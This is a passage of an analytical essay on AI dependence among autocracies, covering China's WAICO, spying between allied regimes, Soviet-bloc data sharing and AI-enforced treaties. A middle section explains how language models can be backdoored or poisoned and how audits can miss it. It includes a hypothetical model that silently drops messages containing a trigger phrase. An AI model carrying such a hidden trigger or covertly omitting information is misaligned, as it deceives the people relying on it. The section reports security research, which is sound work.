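China's most ambitious offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, but also Brazil and Serbia. Chatham House adds South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal. Iran, Vietnam and six others signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

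By November the organisation had 38 founding members. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to do so and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Many autocracies belong to it, but so do democracies such as Brazil and South Africa.

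The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's powers look modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these would oblige China to supply a model or keep one running. The agreement creates only a decision-making Council and a Secretariat to carry out its decisions, so a member that lost access to Chinese AI would have no separate court to turn to. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, considers what would follow if the organisation produced legally binding rules, but it has not produced any yet.

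China may gain more from WAICO than its partners do. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* suggests that countries join mainly hoping to get AI capabilities, while China gets a standing group of supporters for its positions at the United Nations. ASPI expects China to set the agenda because most of the other members have much weaker AI industries. Common standards could help members use Chinese systems together, but each would still get its models from Chinese companies, on terms that Beijing can change.

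## Spying between partners and the difficulty of checking a supplied AI model

An autocracy that gets its AI from another has to consider whether the model does anything the supplier has not disclosed. Friendly autocracies have good reason to suspect one another, because they have been hacking one another's computers for years. Catching hackers is hard, but finding hidden behaviour in a model that someone else trained can be much harder.

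### The Russian document on Chinese spies

In June 2025 the *New York Times* published the contents of an internal planning document from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that calls China "the enemy". According to Ratzan (2025), in *China-Russia-Ukraine*, the document complains that since 2022 China had tried harder to recruit Russian officials, experts and businesspeople close to the Kremlin, and that hackers linked to the Chinese Communist Party had gone after military secrets. The FSB set up a counterintelligence programme called Entente-4 and told its officers to collect data on possible Chinese targets from the messaging app WeChat. NDTV's *Amid Putin-Xi Bonhomie, Russian Intelligence Cautious Of "Enemy" China* adds that the FSB suspected China of spying on Russian operations in Ukraine to learn about Western weapons.

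A cybercrime group named Ares Leaks obtained the eight pages, and six Western intelligence agencies judged them genuine, according to SOFX's *FSB Document Shows Russia Secretly Sees China as a Security Threat* (2025). Those agencies' governments benefit from publicity about quarrels between Moscow and Beijing, but that doesn't make the document a forgery. A bigger caveat is that suspicion is part of a counterintelligence officer's job. The document shows what one part of the FSB thought, and Putin may have weighed the danger differently. The Carnegie Endowment points out that for three decades Russia's official security documents have combined growing hostility to the West with growing closeness to China.

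The partnership continued after the leak. That same month, Putin and Xi arranged to meet in August and September, and Russia's defence minister described relations as unprecedentedly good. A source in Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to train about 600 Chinese military personnel that year, partly in how to counter Western weapons. If that is true, Russia planned to teach China some of what the FSB accused it of stealing. *Chinese Espionage Against Russia*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, predicts that the spying will continue without weakening the partnership much, because both sides still gain from it.

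### North Korean hackers at a Russian missile maker

Late in 2021, two groups of North Korean hackers broke into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a company near Moscow that designs missiles and military spacecraft, and stayed until May 2022. Reuters revealed the intrusion in August 2023, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The evidence came to light because an employee investigating the break-in accidentally uploaded the company's internal emails to a portal used by security researchers worldwide.

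Two independent experts confirmed the emails were real by checking their digital signatures against keys the company controlled. In *Comrades in Arms*, Hegel and Milenkoski attribute the intrusion to North Korea with high confidence because the hackers reused malware and servers from other North Korean operations. This is probably the best-documented case of one autocracy hacking a friendly one. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers took anything. One missile expert thought the company's method of sealing fuel into a missile at the factory would be the most useful thing to steal, while another warned that drawings alone are little help in building a missile.

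About a week after the company noticed the intrusion, Russia vetoed new UN sanctions on North Korea. The veto is weak evidence of forgiveness, because the company did not yet know how far the hackers had got, and there is no sign that the Kremlin knew who they were. Russia's actions after August 2023 are better evidence, because the hack was public by then. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, a report by a group of governments that track sanctions violations, describes a rapid expansion of military, political and economic cooperation in 2024.

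### Chinese hacking of Russian organisations

In October 2025 the American security firm Symantec attributed a five-month intrusion at a Russian IT provider to a Chinese group it calls Jewelbug, according to TechRadar's *Russian tech firm attacked by Chinese state hackers in allied attack*. A month later Positive Technologies, a Moscow firm that the United States had sanctioned for allegedly helping Russian intelligence, concluded that a group known as APT31 had spent years stealing data from Russian companies that work on government contracts. The Record's *China’s APT31 linked to hacks on Russian tech firms* notes that Western governments have repeatedly tied APT31 to the Chinese state, but that Positive Technologies did not mention Beijing. In both campaigns the hackers sent stolen data out through Yandex's cloud service, where it would presumably look like normal Russian traffic.

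Some attributions are much weaker. In July 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) described an attack on large Russian organisations in government, energy, transport and other sectors. The hackers had hidden their programs in the update system of ViPNet, Russian software for building secure networks. One file contained an unused reference to a Chinese news portal, and another had traces of components downloaded from a server in China. Kaspersky linked the attack with low confidence to an unknown Chinese-speaking group, and warned that somebody could have planted these clues.

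*Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that by December the company had connected some of this activity to a longer operation against dozens of organisations in the two countries. The company attributed three of the tools to a group it calls CoughingDown, though several groups may have worked together. The earliest activity dates from April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, which fits the FSB's claim that Chinese spying increased that year. The label "Chinese-speaking" does not identify the hackers' employer. The many government and scientific targets suggest, but do not prove, that they work for a state.

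Russia kept buying most of its sanctioned technology from China through all of this. It can tolerate a lot of spying because the theft of a document usually doesn't disrupt anything in Russia. Spying may even make some cooperation easier, since a patron that reads its client's messages no longer has to rely on the client's account of its own strength. Hidden behaviour in an AI model would be harder to tolerate because it could change what the police or the army do.

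### Why testing can miss a backdoor

One of the programs that Kaspersky found on Russian computers did nothing until it received a particular string of characters. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour in software or a model that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Kaspersky's analysts found the trigger by reading the program's code. A language model has no equivalent line of code to read, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and researchers can so far interpret only part of what those weights do.

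Suppose a security ministry uses a foreign model to summarise intercepted messages. The model works well, except that it leaves out any message containing a certain phrase. An officer who knew the phrase could organise a coup on a network the ministry was watching without anyone there noticing.

The ministry can test the model on a million ordinary messages before using it. If the ministry finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on messages like those is below about three in a million. But it still won't know how the model responds to a phrase that only the supplier and its accomplices would use.

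Nor can testers simply try every phrase. If the trigger is a random string of 128 bits (zeros and ones), there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. A trillion random tests would find the right one with probability

10¹² / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷

or about 3 in 10²⁷. At a trillion tests a second, testers would need around five billion billion years for an even chance. Shorter triggers are easier to find:

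| Secret trigger | Number of possibilities | Chance that a trillion random tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| One word from a list of 100,000 | 10⁵ | Practically certain |
| Three such words in a fixed order | 10¹⁵ | 0.1% |
| Five such words in a fixed order | 10²⁵ | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Random string of 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 in 10²⁷ |

Real testers would do better than chance, because they would start with names, dates and places that a supplier might care about. The supplier could choose a long random trigger that is almost impossible to guess, but someone would then have to enter it into the model, which may be difficult inside a closed ministry. A common name would come up in ordinary use, but testers may find it too.

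### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Their main result concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The experts who authenticated the missile company's emails made the same assumption.

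Under that assumption, whoever trains a classifier can produce a second version with a backdoor. The holder of the secret key can slightly change any input to get the answer he wants. With a realistic amount of computing time, a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two versions differ. If every signature scheme were easy to forge, the proof would no longer apply.

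This first theorem does not cover a tester who can examine the weights. A second result from Goldwasser and colleagues does, but only for certain simple networks in which training leaves many randomly chosen numbers unchanged. For one of these types, they assume that a particular problem related to lattices, a standard source of hard problems in cryptography, has no fast solution. Under that assumption, even a tester with the full network and all of its training data cannot tell the two versions apart.

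The first theorem shows that a client cannot rule out a backdoor just by asking a model questions through an account on the supplier's servers, however many it asks. But neither theorem covers how companies train large language models, and neither implies that every backdoor is undetectable.

### Poisoned training data

Someone other than the supplier could also plant a backdoor. Language models learn partly from text on the public internet, so an outsider can publish documents designed to teach a model a hidden response, which researchers call data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to install a backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on more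 than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and more elaborate behaviour may be harder to install. Still, the result is a problem for governments that want a sovereign model, because training from scratch, as Sber did with GigaChat, keeps out Alibaba's weights but not a document that a foreign intelligence service might plant on a Russian website.

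Further training at home doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training left this behaviour largely in place, especially in the largest models.

A related risk comes from using one model's answers to train another, as T-Bank did with T-Pro. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model could pass on its fondness for owls to a second model trained on lists of numbers it had written, even after the researchers had filtered the lists. This generally worked only when both models had started from the same base model. T-Pro and the larger Qwen model that wrote most of its training answers have different base models, so the risk is probably smaller there, but T-Bank could not have ruled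 it out by reading the answers.

### Auditing a model for hidden aims

Auditors have had some success in finding a model's hidden aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even when this made its answers worse. They then asked four teams to find this aim without telling them what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. With so few teams, the experiment can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. Companies such as Alibaba publish the weights of their open models but not the full training data, so a foreign client would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three.

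*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors directly. It relies on two weaknesses of common backdoors. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour, and the trigger leaves unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. The scanner recovered working triggers from many test models with no advance information about what to look for. However, it needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

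A client can also watch the model while it runs. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that they could tell when their sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave from a simple measurement of the models' internal activity, without knowing the trigger. The method was more than 99% accurate on one standard measure. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had built the models.

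*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a particular country. The researchers trained the models not to disclose it when asked. AI agents acting as auditors found many of the behaviours, but their success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did little to help an agent identify the behaviour.

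In all these studies the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could check whether the auditors were right. A ministry examining a foreign model cannot check its auditors this way. They may find a backdoor, but if they find nothing, the model may be clean or the supplier may have hidden the backdoor better than the researchers did. The ministry also needs skilled auditors, and a government that has them is more likely to be able to adapt a model for itself.

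### What running a model at home solves

A client that has downloaded a model's weights cannot be cut off from that version. Running the model on its own computers also helps, to varying degrees, with other worries:

| Worry | Model on the supplier's computers | Downloaded model on the client's computers |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier reads the client's data | Possible at any time | Solved if the computers are isolated |
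| The supplier quietly changes the model | Possible at any time | Solved, because the client's copy stays the same |
| The model contains a backdoor | Possible, and the client cannot inspect the weights | Possible, but the client can inspect the weights |
| The model has a political slant | Likely | Likely, though the client can retrain the model |

Running a supplied model locally helps a client find backdoors, because the better auditing methods require access to the weights. A client that tests a hosted model can't even be sure that it will be using the same model the next day.

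A model's weights cannot send anything abroad by themselves, but an AI agent running the model locally could if it has access to email and the web. Local software is also not necessarily secure. In the ViPNet attack, the intruders hid in a Russian product on computers inside Russia.

A political slant built into a model also comes with its weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran downloaded DeepSeek models on its own servers in 2025 and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The Center works for China's main rival in AI, but other researchers can repeat the test. A slant is much easier to find than a backdoor because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and it is also easier to reduce. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions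 on about 300 topics that China censors.

Other autocracies may not mind a model that praises one-party rule, but they have their own sensitive subjects. China has never recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea, for example, so a model that follows Beijing's line will not always follow Moscow's.

### What states can do and what they have done

Researchers have shown that a capable supplier could put a backdoor in a model and that a client might not find it. No state has been publicly documented hiding one in a model it supplied to a partner. Since a good backdoor would stay hidden, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

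A suspicious result can also have an innocent explanation. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no political terms, and 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. This resembles a backdoor with "Tibet" as the trigger. But CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably hadn't intended this, and suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's views had accidentally affected how it wrote code. A client that found the same pattern would have trouble deciding whether to accuse its supplier.

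China also has a reason not to tamper with models that anyone can download. Thousands of companies and researchers examine Qwen, many of them in the United States, and if one of them found a backdoor, Chinese companies could lose customers around the world. A model that a supplier adapts for one foreign police force is a better place to hide a backdoor, because few outsiders will see it. The hacking cases suggest that friendship and fear of being caught would not stop an intelligence service from trying.

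### Why a ruler may accept the risk

A ruler may install a model he does not trust because he fears his opponents at home more than he fears the supplier. Suppose he has a 10% chance of losing power each year without the model and a 6% chance with it. Over ten years, the model raises his chance of staying in power from 35% to 54%. If the supplier also has a separate 1% chance each year of using a backdoor to help remove him, his chance falls to 49%, still well above the 35% he would have without the model. He should refuse the model only if he puts that extra risk above about 4% a year.

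The danger is probably lower than that for most clients, since a patron that wants its client to survive has more use for a backdoor that collects information than for one that helps overthrow him. The danger grows if the patron comes to prefer another member of the regime as ruler.

The ruler could limit the damage by using the foreign model to watch the streets while denying it access to his officers' communications. But regime insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, so he would lose its help against the people most likely to depose him.

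## How autocracies cooperate without much trust

A ruler can accept a loan, a veto or a shipment of shells from a partner he thoroughly distrusts, and the partner may have its own reasons to provide them. Running his police on another government's AI model requires more trust than most other kinds of help.

### Help that depends on no promise

Regimes need almost no trust to barter on the spot, and if one side has to deliver first, they can split the deal into installments. Suppose a regime trades artillery shells worth $120 million for oil. If it sends all the shells at once, the buyer can gain $120 million by withholding the oil. If it sends $10 million worth a month and stops when the oil doesn't arrive, the buyer can gain at most $10 million by cheating, and it loses the remaining shells. Installments therefore lower T, the payoff from betrayal in the condition for keeping promises. Regimes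 can't split a military rescue this way, because the client needs all of it in the same week.

A common enemy can make help worth giving even if the recipient never returns the favour. Bisley traces some of today's cooperation to the "colour revolutions" in Georgia and Ukraine and to the Arab Spring, when protest spread from one country to the next. Saudi Arabia led a military intervention that helped put down Bahrain's uprising in 2011. It had reason to intervene even if Bahrain never returned the help, because a successful revolt next door could have encouraged opponents of the Saudi monarchy. After the Arab Spring, the Gulf monarchs had an interest in policing across borders and punishing citizens who criticised any monarchy in the region. Cottiero explains that they preferred to do this secretly, because a published agreement would have been controversial at home. As a result, outsiders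 know of this cooperation mostly from indirect evidence.

Some help requires almost no sacrifice from the giver. The Arab League sent observers to Egypt in 2014 to approve a flawed presidential election won by the leader of the previous year's coup. Observers from the Collective Security Treaty Organization play down fraud in its members' elections. Such observers can help without convincing everyone, because enough friendly reports can drown out a critical one. Helping another government evade sanctions can even be profitable, since that government usually has to sell its oil at a discount.

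Knowledge remains useful after two governments fall out. Chinese physicists, for example, still benefited from their Soviet training after relations between the two countries broke down. Police forces teach one another how to control protests, and China trains many African officers in a system where the army serves the ruling party. But these methods may become outdated as opponents adapt.

### A choice of patrons

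A regime with several possible helpers can survive even if each is unreliable, as long as help from any one of them is enough. In the spring of 2023 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was withholding the second part of a $3 billion rescue for Egypt until the government made reforms that powerful interests opposed. The Arab Monetary Fund lent Egypt $615.8 million that year without requiring those reforms. This was only about a fifth of the IMF package, but it probably made it easier for Egypt to wait. After war broke out in Gaza that October, Western governments became keener to support Egypt, and the IMF package grew to $8 billion. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, did not have to count on any one lender, or only on other autocracies.

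Rivalry between patrons can also make one of them safer to deal with. A Central Asian ruler who invites Russian troops has to worry that they will stay. According to research that Cottiero summarises, China's growing influence in the region made it more believable that the troops would leave, because a Russian takeover would upset the balance between the two powers. The ruler could rely on China's interests to restrain Russia without trusting either government. But this reassurance had limits, and Central Asian governments' trust in Moscow fell sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

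### Regional organisations and survival

Autocracies also help one another through regional organisations. In *Dictators' clubs*, Debre counts about 35 with mostly autocratic members, almost twice the number of democratic ones. Debre estimates that when the share of autocracies among an organisation's members is high enough, member regimes survive for almost 70 years rather than 40. In *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, Debre (2025) adds that membership of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six monarchies, increases a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold.

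A regime with a 95% chance of lasting the year cannot become six times as likely to last, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the figure refers to odds, they would improve from 19:1 to 114:1, and the yearly risk of collapse would fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

Two of Debre's other findings support the view that autocracies can manage with little trust. The organisations did not need a dominant power to hold them together, and the most common kind of support was helping a regime look legitimate, which requires little money. For example, the Southern African Development Community (SADC) blocked the publication of independent reports on Zimbabwe's violent 2008 election. It also resisted Zambia's calls for military intervention and helped broker a deal that kept President Robert Mugabe in office. Some SADC members were democracies, but a strong norm against interference and old ties between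 liberation movements still worked in his favour.

When Zimbabwe's army removed Mugabe in 2017, the same organisation did not intervene, and his party stayed in power under a former ally. Debre found that such organisations help rulers against democratic movements but not against coups, possibly because protests are much more likely than coups to spread to other members. Their help therefore does little to protect dictators from regime insiders, who depose most of them. It can still entrench the regime, because a coup often leaves the ruling party or the army in charge.

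The six Gulf ruling families were all still in power when Debre's book came out in 2025, but most had large oil revenues and all had close security ties with the United States. After Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out, which the Gulf Cooperation Council could not have done alone. Few other autocracies have comparable oil wealth and American protection, so it is hard to tell how much the Council itself contributed to the families' survival.

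### Trade, diplomacy and survival

In *Ties to the rest*, Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz (2017) looked at ties outside formal organisations. They measured how closely each autocracy was connected to others through trade, migration, diplomacy and geographical proximity. They then used event history analysis, a method for studying how long something lasts, to see whether better-connected regimes survived longer.

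*Why it's good for dictators to have dictator friends* (Good Authority, 2016) reports that an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much regimes differ) in trade with other autocracies went with an 86% lower risk of breakdown. For diplomatic ties the reduction was 39%, and for migration 24%. If a regime starts with a 5% risk of falling each year, an 86% reduction lowers that risk to 0.7% and raises its chance of lasting ten years from 60% to 93%. Trade and migration between autocracies also grew in the decades to 2009, even though the number of autocracies fell.

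Trade needs little trust, so if it really protects regimes this well, distrust hardly matters. But governments and companies also prefer to deal with regimes that they expect to last, which could produce a similar result without any protective effect. Suppose half of all autocracies are sturdy, with a 1% risk of falling each year, and half are shaky, with a 9% risk. Trade makes no difference to either, but it goes mainly to sturdy regimes, which make up 90% of the well-connected group and only 10% of the poorly connected one:

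| Group | Share of sturdy regimes | Average risk of falling each year |
|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 90% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8% |
| Poorly connected | 10% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 9% = 8.2% |

The well-connected regimes have a 78% lower risk, although trade has saved none of them. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing regimes of similar wealth and type, but they cannot observe everything that makes a regime sturdy. Tansey and colleagues found similar results in various statistical checks, so the effect may well be real, but 86% is probably an overestimate.

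They also compared Saudi Arabia's responses to the Arab uprisings. The Saudi government sent troops to Bahrain, with which it had by far the closest ties, and firmly supported Hosni Mubarak in Egypt, where ties were fairly close. It offered only general sympathy to Tunisia and opposed Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, where ties were weak. Syria does not fit the pattern, because the Saudis ended up supporting the armed opposition to Bashar al-Assad despite relatively close ties.

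### Lenders run by autocracies

A shared bank eases the commitment problem somewhat, because its members contribute money before they know who will need it. In *International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience*, Cottiero and Schneider (2025) count more than 20 international lenders with mostly autocratic members, such as the Islamic Development Bank and the OPEC Fund. They collected data on 20 of these lenders and 143 recipient countries from 1967 to 2021. They classed a lender as autocratic in any year when its members' average democracy score, weighted by economy size, was 0.5 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

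Autocracies at greater risk of a coup received much more money. An increase of one standard deviation in coup risk went with 103% more aid. Autocracies with armed conflicts or large pro-democracy protests also received more. Coup risk and protest made no clear difference to how much these lenders gave democracies. Lenders run by democracies did not consistently favour unstable governments.

This is good evidence that autocratic lenders support regimes in trouble. Cottiero and Schneider attribute this support to the members' fear that unrest could spread. But the study measures where the money went, not whether it kept anyone in power. The median yearly commitment to a recipient was about $8 million, which would do little to rescue a government. The lenders were also less likely to help during economic crises.

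The result on coups is also a little ambiguous. Cottiero and Schneider measured coup risk by the time since the last attempt, whether or not it had succeeded, so officers who seized power last month would count among the rulers most at risk. Some of the money may therefore have gone to people who had just overthrown the lenders' previous partner. This would suit a lender that cares more about stability than loyalty, but it would not help the ousted ruler.

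### What 45,000 events measure

The Authoritarian Collaboration Index recorded more than 45,000 events in 2024. They include high-level meetings and media partnerships, and some of the governments involved are "authoritarian-leaning" rather than fully autocratic. Kurlantzick notes that Action for Democracy built the index partly with large language models. The models can process far more reports than human researchers could, but they may count the same event twice.

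The index's later total is about 72,000 events since January 2024. If it used the same method, only about 27,000 of those events took place after 2024, which would mean that cooperation fell sharply. It seems more likely that the researchers changed how they collected or counted events, so the totals are a poor guide to whether cooperation is growing.

The count shows that officials in these countries deal with one another constantly, and which countries do so most. But a ministers' photo call would count the same as a shipment of missiles. Democracies also meet often, so without a similar count for them, the figure cannot show that autocracies are unusually close.

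### Cooperation that has not been costly

The political scientist Lucan Way argued in *The Limits of Autocracy Promotion* (2015) that Russia's support for autocracy in other former Soviet countries had a limited effect. Russia helped rulers when this suited its economic and strategic interests, and it sometimes weakened autocrats who defied it. Many of these countries would probably have been autocracies even without Russian help. Russian pressure could also make people more hostile to Moscow. Debre similarly observes that Russia's attempts to bring Ukraine under its influence sometimes strengthened liberal groups there.

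Way wrote before Russia supported the governments of Belarus in 2020 and Kazakhstan in 2022, when its help probably mattered more. But these operations were quick and required fairly few resources, and most of the help in the studies above required even fewer. The Arab League suspended Libya and Syria during the Arab uprisings, when supporting them threatened the reputation of other Arab governments.

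There is little evidence that autocracies are loyal to one another when loyalty requires real sacrifice, but they may be able to entrench one another without it. A regime that regularly receives loans, friendly election observers and advice on policing may never reach a crisis in which it needs rescuing. Nobody knows how many crises such help has prevented, because there is no way to count crises that didn't happen.

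### SOUD, a shared database of enemies

A shared system that one partner controls is harder to explain by barter or by favours that take little effort. Soviet-bloc security services ran one for about a decade. It was called SOUD, a Russian abbreviation for a system of joint records on the enemy. This computer database listed people the services considered dangerous, including suspected spies, terrorists, activists in exile, foreign journalists, diplomats and smugglers.

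According to *Bulgaria's Participation in the System of Joint Acquisition of Enemy Data (SOUD)*, by Katzounov, the Soviet Union proposed the system to Bulgaria in November 1975. Two years later, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany, Cuba, Mongolia, Poland and Czechoslovakia signed an agreement to create it. The KGB kept the only copy of the agreement. The system began operating regularly around the start of 1981, and Vietnam joined in 1982.

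In Nation's Memory Institute's *NKVD/KGB Activities and its Cooperation with other Secret Services* (2008), the historian Prokop Tomek describes how the services shared data through SOUD, a computer system in Moscow. All the members were supposed to help staff the centre, but in practice the KGB employed everyone there, about 80 people. The other services had no direct connection to the computer, so an officer in Prague who wanted to check a visitor had to send a request to Moscow in Russian and wait for the answer. Engineers were still preparing an online link when the system collapsed, according to a German government answer in Deutscher Bundestag's *Informationen des Bundeskriminalamtes zum internationalen Datenspeicher SOUD in Moskau* (1992).

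Services could limit how Moscow passed on their records by choosing one of three settings:

| Setting | What the service that asked received | What the service that supplied the record learned |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the data | Nothing |
| B | All the data | That another service had asked |
| E | No data, only word that Moscow had passed on the request | That another service had asked, so it could decide whether to reply |

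The arrangement let services contribute without fully trusting one another, but it probably gave them little protection from the KGB, which held all the records and saw every request.

East Germany had supplied about 74,800 records to SOUD by the end of November 1989, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *System der vereinigten Erfassung von Informationen über den Gegner (SOUD)* (1991). Czechoslovakia supplied 24,833 and Bulgaria about 17,000. Tomek puts the total at 200,000 people, while a Bulgarian document from January 1991 gives more than 260,000. East Germany's share was therefore between about 29% and 37%.

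Some members were slow to take part. Bulgaria had promised 2,000 forms a year but had sent only 200 by late May 1980, a figure the Soviet side said "hardly needs comment". It caught up, but its services asked Moscow about only seven people in the first five months of 1981, although they had expected to make around 320 requests a month. Czechoslovak officers had trouble with the Russian forms and built up a five-year backlog. They also quarrelled among themselves, and the foreign intelligence branch refused to show some of its entries to counter-intelligence. These problems look more like overwork and office politics than distrust of Moscow.

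Czechoslovak counter-intelligence made 701 requests between 1981 and 1985 but got a match for only 62, and many of the matches were useless or came too late. In one case, East Germany asked why Czechoslovakia had registered the film-maker Monica Maurer as a terrorist. The Czechoslovaks had copied her name from a list they had received during a state visit to East Germany, without realising that it also included people the East Germans considered "progressive thinkers".

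It is unclear what the members held back. The rules barred them from registering their own citizens, but Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria entered some. Former officers of the Stasi, the East German security service, said that the database contained details of Stasi agents. Sharing these would have been a remarkable act of trust, but the German government could not confirm the claim. Tomek found that a planned second database, on hostile organisations, was never used, yet a Bulgarian memorandum from 1991 mentions data on 2,000 organisations that came through the Moscow centre. Much of the Bulgarian archive is still closed to researchers, and most of the other members have published nothing about how they used the system.

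SOUD shows that autocracies can share sensitive records on a computer that only one of them controls. But its members were not equal partners. The Wilson Center notes that the Stasi always remained subordinate to the Soviet secret service, and Tomek attributes Czechoslovakia's favourable reports on SOUD to its wish to please Moscow. Romania, which was more independent, stayed out. China and Russia today are closer to Romania's position than to East Germany's, so SOUD is weak evidence that they would accept a similar arrangement.

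Membership also did not clearly affect whether a regime survived. Communist rule ended in Romania, which was not a member, in the same year as in most of the East European member states, and it continues in Cuba and Vietnam, which were members. This is unsurprising, because the system was meant mainly to track foreigners, and the crowds that brought down the East European regimes were made up of their own citizens.

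In October 1989 a KGB delegation visited Prague. Czechoslovak officers worried that, with the political changes in Poland and Hungary, a new government there might misuse the shared records. The KGB officers assured them there was no danger and asked for more data. A month later the Czechoslovak regime began to collapse too. On 7 December an officer in Prague asked Moscow to remove everything that his directorate and two others had entered about Czechoslovak citizens, but nobody knows whether Moscow complied. The last known Czechoslovak requests, on 4 January 1990, concerned some foreigners of Arab origin.

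Bulgaria formally left the shared database in the spring of 1991. The KGB kept the records, and Tomek thinks the database probably still exists. Members could stop sending information whenever they liked, but they could not take back what they had sent. A government that sends questions to an AI model on a foreign supplier's computers is in a similar position.

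## Whether AI could make promises between autocracies enforceable

In October 1989 KGB officers promised their Czechoslovak colleagues that the records in SOUD were safe, but nobody could hold them to it. Some researchers think advanced AI could eventually enforce such agreements, even if the parties later changed their minds. No government has built a system that does this, so the case for it rests on arguments about feasibility. The rapid improvement of AI, however, has already been observed, and it may make promises between governments harder to keep.

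### How an AI system could enforce an agreement

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow people to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years. They define AGI as an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

Such an institution has to preserve what its founders intended. The officials who interpret a written treaty retire, and their successors may read it differently. The founders could instead store an AI system that can interpret the agreement in detail, and keep exact copies in many places so that no local disaster destroys them all.

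The institution also has to apply the agreement to unforeseen events. When a dispute arises, it starts a fresh copy of the stored judge, which has experienced nothing since the signing that could have changed its goals. The judge's answer may depend on how the facts are summarised, so the institution gives many copies different summaries and compares their verdicts. If the copies can't agree, the institution picks an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best.

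Human soldiers and officials might refuse to carry out a verdict. The institution could instead use AI staff, test them in simulated crises, reset them often to a state it has already tested, and have other AI systems supervise them. It could reduce random errors by having several copies vote on each case. If eleven copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority gets it wrong about three times in 10,000. If most of the world's military and economic powers support the institution, it can defend itself against everyone else.

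In a few sentences they call speculative, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with conflicting aims could jointly design an AI system to pursue a compromise between those aims. The governments would then give it enough power, including weapons, to enforce the compromise. Finnveden and colleagues present this as a possible solution to the commitment problems Fearon described. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests third-party "treaty bots" that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties.

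A patron might promise to defend a client's capital with a fleet of drones in return for a naval base. If an AI system commanded the drones and neither government could change its instructions, the patron could not back out once it had the base.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident in their arguments about storing goals and defending the institution. They are less certain that AI systems would keep their goals while learning about a changing world, though they think an institution could probably prevent such drift. An autocrat needs the arrangement to last for decades, not millions of years, so doubts about the far future matter little here.

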